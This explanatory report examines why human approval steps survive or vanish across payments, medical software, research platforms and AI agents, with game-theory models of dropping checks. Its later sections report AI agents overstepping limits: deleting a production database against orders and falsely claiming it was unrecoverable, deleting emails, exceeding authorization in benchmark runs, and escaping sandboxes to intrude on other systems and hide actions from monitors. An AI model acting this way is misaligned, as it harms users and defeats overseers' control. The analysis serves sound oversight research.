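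Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 other organizations. It lets customers approve an agent's purchases whether or not they are present at checkout. If the customer is present, the agent shows them the final basket and price, and they approve it with a digital signature. A customer who will be away can't confirm at checkout, so they sign instructions beforehand, such as a description of the item, a maximum price and a deadline. The agent may then buy anything that fits. If there is a dispute, the shop and the bank can use the signed instructions as evidence of what the customer authorized.

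Suppose someone wants two concert tickets for no more than €150 the moment they go on sale. If other buyers use agents that don't wait for approval, a customer who insists on approving the final basket may get nothing. This race is slower than the one in trading, but it also leads people to set limits beforehand. Like Citigroup's limits, these stop only the problems someone thought of, so a €150 limit wouldn't prevent the agent from buying two seats behind a pillar.

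EU law may hold back purchases that an AI agent makes under instructions the customer signed in advance. Strong authentication ties an approval to an amount and a payee, and the customer may know neither when signing. An agent can still use the exemption for small payments, or a payment firm can treat the purchase as initiated by the shop under an earlier authorization. Whether the human step at checkout lasts will probably depend on how far banks and regulators accept these arrangements for agents.

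### Software that advises doctors

US law treats medical software differently depending on whether a doctor can check its reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that supports clinical decisions isn't a medical device, so its developer doesn't need approval from the Food and Drug Administration. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to a health professional who can independently review the basis for each one instead of relying mainly on the software. Software that analyzes medical images or advises patients directly doesn't qualify.

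A developer that wants to remove the doctor from a decision generally has to show the FDA that its product is safe and effective. In 2018, for instance, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. It was the first product of its kind to give a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Its developer had to test it in a trial with 900 patients, and it detected about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease.

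A software company normally gains by removing a human step, but here keeping one lets it avoid the cost and delay of an FDA review. The law can't ensure that the step does any good, because it depends on whether doctors are able to check a recommendation, not on how often they do. A doctor with ten minutes per patient may accept the software's advice as readily as the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a command.

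In January 2026, the FDA loosened its interpretation of the law. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a single recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a medical device. Under the new guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. This is reasonable, since adding bad options to a list doesn't help the doctor. But it also moves the software a little further from Karnofsky's idea of a tool, which shows its user the alternatives. The developer decides when only one option is appropriate, a judgment a doctor might have wanted to check.

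### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. The state could do this because its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular state rules for companies that agree to a supervised trial.

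At launch, the trial covered about 190 common drugs and excluded painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Patients paid $4 for a renewal and answered the software's questions about their condition and history. The software passed uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance covering the software's decisions.

Doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs before the software worked alone. Finding no serious errors in those 250 would rule out only an error rate above about 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The initial review can therefore catch a badly designed system, but it reveals little about rare mistakes such as a dangerous combination of drugs. Later checks of a sample of prescriptions would have to find those.

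Prescription renewals are a sensible place to begin removing the human step. A doctor has already chosen the drug, the patient has already taken it, and a patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking a drug they need. In that case, the human step harms the patient's health as well as costing money. But a renewal is also when a doctor might notice that the drug no longer suits the patient, and a short online interview could miss that.

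### A research platform that still asks

Scientists who use shared computers have kept a human step that no law requires. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform on which AI agents write and repair scientific workflows. A workflow is a set of linked computing jobs, such as the steps that turn radio telescope data into an image of a black hole. The platform runs agents from several companies, including Claude Code and Codex, on computers that many researchers share.

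By default, an agent can read anything it needs and edit files in the user's project without asking. It must ask before changing files elsewhere in the user's home directory, because this could alter the agent's permissions. It must also ask every time it submits a workflow to the shared computers, even if the user has turned off confirmations for routine commands.

The platform sets this policy, not the agent's developer, so Anthropic can change the default in Claude Code without changing what a research facility requires. An organization that deploys agents can keep a human step after the developer has dropped it, if it is willing to configure the software and put up with the complaints.

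The approval step adds relatively little delay here because workflows take minutes or hours. In one case, the agent repaired a failed workflow with the user's approval and ran it again in 8 minutes and 34 seconds. If the approval took 20 seconds, it added about 4 percent to the running time. The same delay would have added 0.6 percent to another workflow, which ran for 54 minutes. A mistaken submission can waste computing time that other researchers were waiting for. Every job also runs under the identity of the user, who is responsible for it.

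Thareja and colleagues would let agents resubmit repaired workflows on their own if there were evidence that they did so reliably. The platform collects this evidence by recording whether a workflow runs successfully after an agent's repair and asking the user whether the agent's suggestion helped. They had no such feedback to evaluate when they wrote the paper, so agents still could not resubmit workflows on their own. Like the EU's exemption for payment firms with little fraud, this policy would remove a human step only after a good record.

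The platform is weak evidence about competition, however. A public grant funds it, its developers are its main users, and they don't claim that any institution uses it in production. Few rivals could attract its users by prompting them less often. The platform shows that a submission prompt is workable, but not that one would survive in a product competing with Claude Code for customers.

### Which conditions protect the human step?

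A human step might survive because a rule binds every competitor, the firm pays for the harm, nobody can undo the action, or the delay is small compared with what is at stake.

| Case | Rule requires the step of everyone | Firm pays for the harm | Action can be undone | Delay is small beside the stake | Human step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stock orders | No | Mostly | Rarely | No | Gone |
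| EU online payments | Yes, with exemptions | Often | Often, by refund | Yes | Survives |
| US software that advises doctors | Yes, unless the FDA reviews the product | Partly | Often not | Usually | Survives |
| Prescription renewals in Utah | No, during the trial | Insured | Partly | No | Mostly gone |
| Workflow submission in PegasusAI Studio | Only on that platform | Partly | Computing time is lost | Yes | Survives |

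Irreversibility explains the least about where human steps have survived. Completed stock trades are hard to undo, and after Knight's accident the New York Stock Exchange canceled trades in only six stocks, yet people no longer approve individual trades. Banks can often refund card payments, but European customers still approve many of them. Irreversibility is a good reason to want a human check, and it probably influences the people who write rules, but it doesn't stop a competitor from going faster without one.

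Liability helps less than one might expect, and it protects safety more reliably than it protects the human step. Knight bore nearly all of its loss, yet it hadn't connected a $2 million limit to its router. In October 2011 it had lost almost $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it responded by fixing that particular problem. A firm can only respond to a loss it foresees. If it does foresee the loss, it may choose a better automated check over a person, which is the better choice under the break-even formula when people miss most of the danger.

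A human step has a stronger record of surviving when a rule requires it of everyone than when firms adopt it on their own. This helps explain why European shops ask for authentication while American shops mostly don't, and why traders accept a 15-minute halt but not a one-second wait of their own. But a rule works only if someone enforces it. Knight broke the market access rule for more than a year, despite annual reviews and a certificate from its chief executive, until the accident exposed the violation. A rule can also disappear as soon as one government sees an advantage in relaxing it, as Utah did. If the trial there goes well for Doctronic, its competitors will want the same permission.

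All five cases fit the idea that a human step survives when the task can tolerate the delay it adds. People approve payments and workflows, where a few seconds hardly matter, but not trades, where a few milliseconds determine who profits. This also explains why Utah began with renewals, since waiting days for an appointment is harder to justify for a routine renewal than for a first diagnosis of a serious illness.

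Five cases are too few to separate these explanations reliably. Regulators tend to require a human step where it costs little, so the two conditions that best fit the cases usually occur together. Nobody has tried requiring human approval of every trade, and doing so would probably drive trading to another country instead of slowing it down.

Approval prompts in coding agents had neither protection when Anthropic changed its default. No law required them, and a 20-second interruption is long compared with a command that takes a second. Code review before a merge is better protected, because one decision covers many hours of work. According to figures that Hsu and colleagues cite, the payments company Stripe still had people review the more than 1,300 agent-produced pull requests it merged each week. But no rule prevents a competitor from skipping that review, and the pressure to do so grows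 as agents write code faster.

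## Have AI accidents, laws or agreements put the human step back?

AI accidents, laws and agreements have mostly not put the human step back. After accidents, AI companies have added software limits and monitoring, and in 2026 OpenAI twice paused work on its most capable models, but little of this has led people to approve more of what agents do. Among the best-known AI laws and agreements, only the European Union's AI Act requires people to confirm a system's output before anyone acts on it, and that requirement covers a single use.

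### Two companies and a check worth keeping

Suppose companies A and B sell rival coding agents, each with a check that works but annoys users. They share a market that yields $20 million a year in profit. A company that drops the check while its rival keeps it takes $6 million of the rival's profit. Dropping the check also causes accidents that cost the company an average of $4 million a year.

| Yearly profit in $ million | B keeps the check | B drops the check |
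|---|---|---|
| A keeps the check | A 10, B 10 | A 4, B 12 |
| A drops the check | A 12, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. A earns more by dropping the check whatever B does, making 12 instead of 10 if B keeps it and 6 instead of 4 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop the check and earn 6 each, although they would earn 10 each if both kept it.

The dilemma arises only if the check prevents expensive accidents. If dropping it added $0.5 million in accident costs, each company would still earn $9.5 million after both dropped it, and their customers would save a lot of time. Claude Code's old approval prompts were probably closer to this harmless case. Reviewing code before a merge, or approving changes to a production database, may be closer to the dilemma.

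Liability can change the result, but only if a company bears enough of the harm. Suppose accidents cost $8 million a year in total, and half of that falls on customers and other people. Dropping the check brings in $6 million in extra sales whatever the rival does, so a company will drop it unless it bears more than $6 million of the harm, or three quarters. A law that raised the company's share from 50 to 70 percent would compensate more victims, but companies would still drop the check. If each company bore the whole loss, dropping the check would leave it with $8 million instead of $10 million if its rival kept the check, and $2 million instead of $4 million if its rival dropped it, so both would keep it.

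A common rule works if the expected penalty exceeds the $2 million a company gains by dropping the check. If the regulator catches one violation in ten, the fine has to be more than $20 million, which is two years' profit.

Customers could also keep the check in place if they could see which product was safer. If only $3 million of profit moved to the company without the check, that company would earn $9 million instead of $10 million. For that to happen, half of the customers who would otherwise have switched would have to stay. They would need reliable accident figures for both products, which they rarely have.

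The two companies also face this choice every year. If each keeps the check for as long as the other does, a company that drops it gains $2 million in the first year and loses $4 million in every year after that. Default settings are public, so the rival would notice at once. Two patient companies could therefore both keep the check without a formal agreement. This becomes much harder with ten companies, or with a new one that has no customers to lose.

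### A race to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes a more extreme version of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

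A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e (enmity) is how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each such win is worth s × e to it. But it would have won some of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

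s × e / μ = 1/n, so s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. When every team can see every other team's capability, the leader cuts safety just enough to stop the second team from trying to overtake it. With μ = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
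| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

As expected, more teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely. More information does too, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to take risks that an ignorant leader would not. AI companies publish their models' test scores, so today's developers are probably nearer to the right-hand column. This doesn't contradict the point about customers, who would learn about safety, because the harmful information here is about capability.

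The market for coding agents is much less extreme than the race. Many companies can sell agents at once, whereas the race has only one winner. An accident usually hurts one customer instead of everyone, and a company can restore a check the next month because the market, unlike the race, continues. In both models, companies can all end up with less safety than any of them wants. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, merging teams and making agreements to reduce enmity or the number of competitors.

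### Replit's deleted database

Accidents could lead companies to restore the human step without any agreement if removing it did them enough harm. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent also wrongly told him that he couldn't get the data back.

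Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating each customer's test database from the live one, so that an agent working on the test database couldn't damage the live one. Masad also promised a planning-only mode, in which the agent discusses changes to a project without making them.

The planning mode makes the agent close to Karnofsky's tool again, but only for users who select it. Separating the databases protects everyone, including people who never think about safety, and adds no prompts. Two months after the accident, Replit released a new agent that it advertised as able to work on its own for up to 200 minutes. The accident led to firmer limits and an optional human step, while the standard product became more autonomous. This is partly reasonable, because an agent that can't reach the real database needs less supervision.

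Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw in February 2026 also amounted to a request for a planning-only mode. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". When she later asked whether it remembered this, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". That reply is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce such a reply whether or not the instruction was still in its record when it deleted the emails.

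Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". If users blame themselves for such accidents, the developer suffers few of the consequences, so the accident does little to change its incentives. Replit had more reason to act because a customer had publicly blamed its product.

### One run in five

News reports of accidents like these don't show how often agents ignore an instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 documented cases of agents going beyond what their users authorized, and used them to build 286 tasks in ten areas, including office work, travel, finance and healthcare. For each task, they wrote down the user's request, what would count as completing it, and which actions it didn't authorize. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent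 may read the forum but not post a reply from the user's account.

The researchers left the unauthorized actions technically possible to see whether agents would respect a limit that existed only in words. Agents could finish every task without overstepping that limit. A simulated user was available throughout and would refuse any unauthorized action the agent proposed, but never volunteered a warning.

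The researchers ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three software frameworks for agents, which made 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. The agent exceeded its authority in 19.2 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 percent for the best combination, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6 percent for the worst, which used the Chinese model GLM 5.3.

More capable agents weren't more obedient. Three of the four models completed about 95 percent of the tasks, but across the 24 combinations, finishing tasks did not correlate with staying within authority. More reasoning made almost no difference: the rates were 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. These results don't support developers' hope that the next model will make a check unnecessary.

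In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often when they faced only ordinary pressures (23.5 percent of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6 percent). Developers may have trained models more to recognize attacks than to notice the limits of an everyday request.

In 36.6 percent of the cases of overstepping, the unauthorized action caused no safety or privacy harm. The remaining cases make up about 12 percent of all runs. Zhang and colleagues argue that harmless overstepping still matters because users lose control over what is done in their name. That seems right, but a company deciding how much friction to impose has reason to care more about those remaining cases.

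The study also offers some evidence that asking the user helps. Agents asked a question before finishing in 31.8 percent of runs. They overstepped in 14.0 percent of those runs, compared with 21.6 percent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, the framework, the reasoning effort and the area of work. Asking may have prevented some mistakes, or agents may have asked more often when the limit was easier to see.

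A real user would probably help less than the simulated one, who refused every unauthorized proposal. In Anthropic's experiment, the paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Even with the simulated user available to answer, the agents that asked still overstepped in about one run in seven, because asking about one action doesn't stop an agent from taking another.

Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations that had led agents to overstep before, so the 19.2 percent figure isn't the rate for ordinary work. But they counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed in advance, and they limited each run to five minutes. Longer jobs could give agents more opportunities to overstep. A Claude model judged the results, and a person who independently labeled 100 runs agreed with it on 97 percent of the judgments about authority.

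### OpenAI stops its own agents

In the most serious accident of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment at the company in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorized channel and about 700 had joined the intrusion.

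OpenAI responded by shutting down much of its research, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18. The company first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored code execution with tighter restrictions, then reviewed each project before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it planned to release next for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

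People review each project before the agents act, which resembles plan approval on a large scale. Once a project resumes, though, nobody approves the individual actions. Software inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to other AI systems, which examine the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the software detecting a problem. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work.

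An agent could therefore keep going for an hour after the software first detected a problem, which is 360 actions at one every ten seconds. People in this arrangement can only watch the agent and turn it off, and they can't take back data that has already left the organization.

The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it covers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, where tokens cost $19 per pull request, the same percentage would add about $4, the cost of two and a half minutes of a programmer's time. A check that adds expense without delaying work is much easier to keep in a competitive market than one that stops the work. However, OpenAI reports that the stricter security as a whole caused great cost and delay.

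Competition didn't prevent the pause, and OpenAI didn't wait for its main rival to pause too. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days earlier, Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its existing safeguards held. In the two-company game, a company that keeps the check alone loses business. OpenAI may have accepted this because another accident would have done it more harm after the intrusion, or because two weeks is a short time to be behind.

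### A second pause, which has ended

In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). This time OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models and suspended their use of tools. This is the closest any large developer has come to turning its agents back into systems that leave action to humans, and it applied to the company's own research.

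The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) connects the announcement with other incidents OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. While searching federal websites over the summer, its agents had done more than anyone had asked. They posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet and found developers' access keys at the Department of Education. The agencies reported no damage and no leak of nonpublic information. OpenAI promised to resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again.

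The pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed training and its internal use of the models on October 1 and announced this on October 23, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from sandboxes, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and barred internet access during training.

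Outsiders have not confirmed all of these repairs. In a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified this.

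Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety criteria, then released two GPT-6.2 models for professional use on November 17.

Approval prompts were disappearing from products in the same months. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code four days before OpenAI announced its first pause. It announced the same change for most other Claude apps the day before OpenAI said that training had resumed.

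These dates don't establish a link in either direction. The pauses and the new defaults came mostly from different companies and concerned different risks. OpenAI was worried about unreleased models with strong hacking skills, while Anthropic was replacing a prompt that most people clicked through. Both companies relied on restricted environments and on AI systems that watch other AI systems, and neither responded by asking people to approve more actions.

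### What the rules require of people

Governments and AI companies have made many promises about human oversight. Most cover who supervises a system or decides to release it, but not whether anyone approves its actions.

| Measure | Binding? | Must a person approve an agent's action? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, with exceptions |
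| Anthropic's scaling policy, February 2026 | Company policy, which it can change | No |
| Proposals by Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders to slow development | No | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | No |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who can get a loan. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are running. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

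An organization can meet these requirements with an observer who watches a screen and has a stop button. The requirements are stricter only for remote biometric identification, where at least two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. A coding agent or an email assistant normally isn't a high-risk system, so Article 14 wouldn't have protected Lemkin's database or Yue's inbox.

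The duties for most high-risk uses were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier moved them to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, now begin on August 2, 2028. The delay gives a company that planned to remove a human step at least one more year in which Article 14 doesn't affect the decision.

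Anthropic moved in the same direction on February 24, 2026, when a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect. The company had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. Under the new version, it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. The two-company game predicts this, since a company with a large lead can keep a check without losing many customers. The promise covered whether to keep developing a model, and neither version required a person to approve an agent's actions.

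Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model anyway. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training the company's next flagship model. He said no accident had caused the delay. Anthropic was moving more than 100 people to safety and security work, and smaller research projects would continue. Together with OpenAI's pauses, the delay is evidence that large developers sometimes slow down when no rule requires it, though so far only for weeks.

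Amodei doesn't think voluntary delays are enough. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. By November he wanted federal law to require some of this, because he believed nothing else would make all companies comply. Companies would have to assess the risks before each new round of training and before using a model internally. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one.

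Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers agree on a common ceiling for their models' capability until they can monitor the models better. One measure he suggested is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame points out that each company tests on different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing that score. A company could therefore stay under the ceiling by this measure and still build a more capable model than its competitors.

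If a rule requires human approval, an inspector can easily see that a product has an approval step, but finding out whether anyone reads the prompts takes much more work. Citigroup's trader had an approval step with 711 warnings. For such a rule to provide any safety, a regulator would need evidence of what reviewers catch, such as results from planting errors for them to find, as Hsu and colleagues propose.

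The White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29 does not require a person to approve what an AI plans before it acts. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and give a board committee responsibility for the subject. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so it adds no penalty for dropping a check in the two-company game. Its auditors could still change the outcome if they published comparable accident figures for each company's agents, because customers could then choose the safer one.
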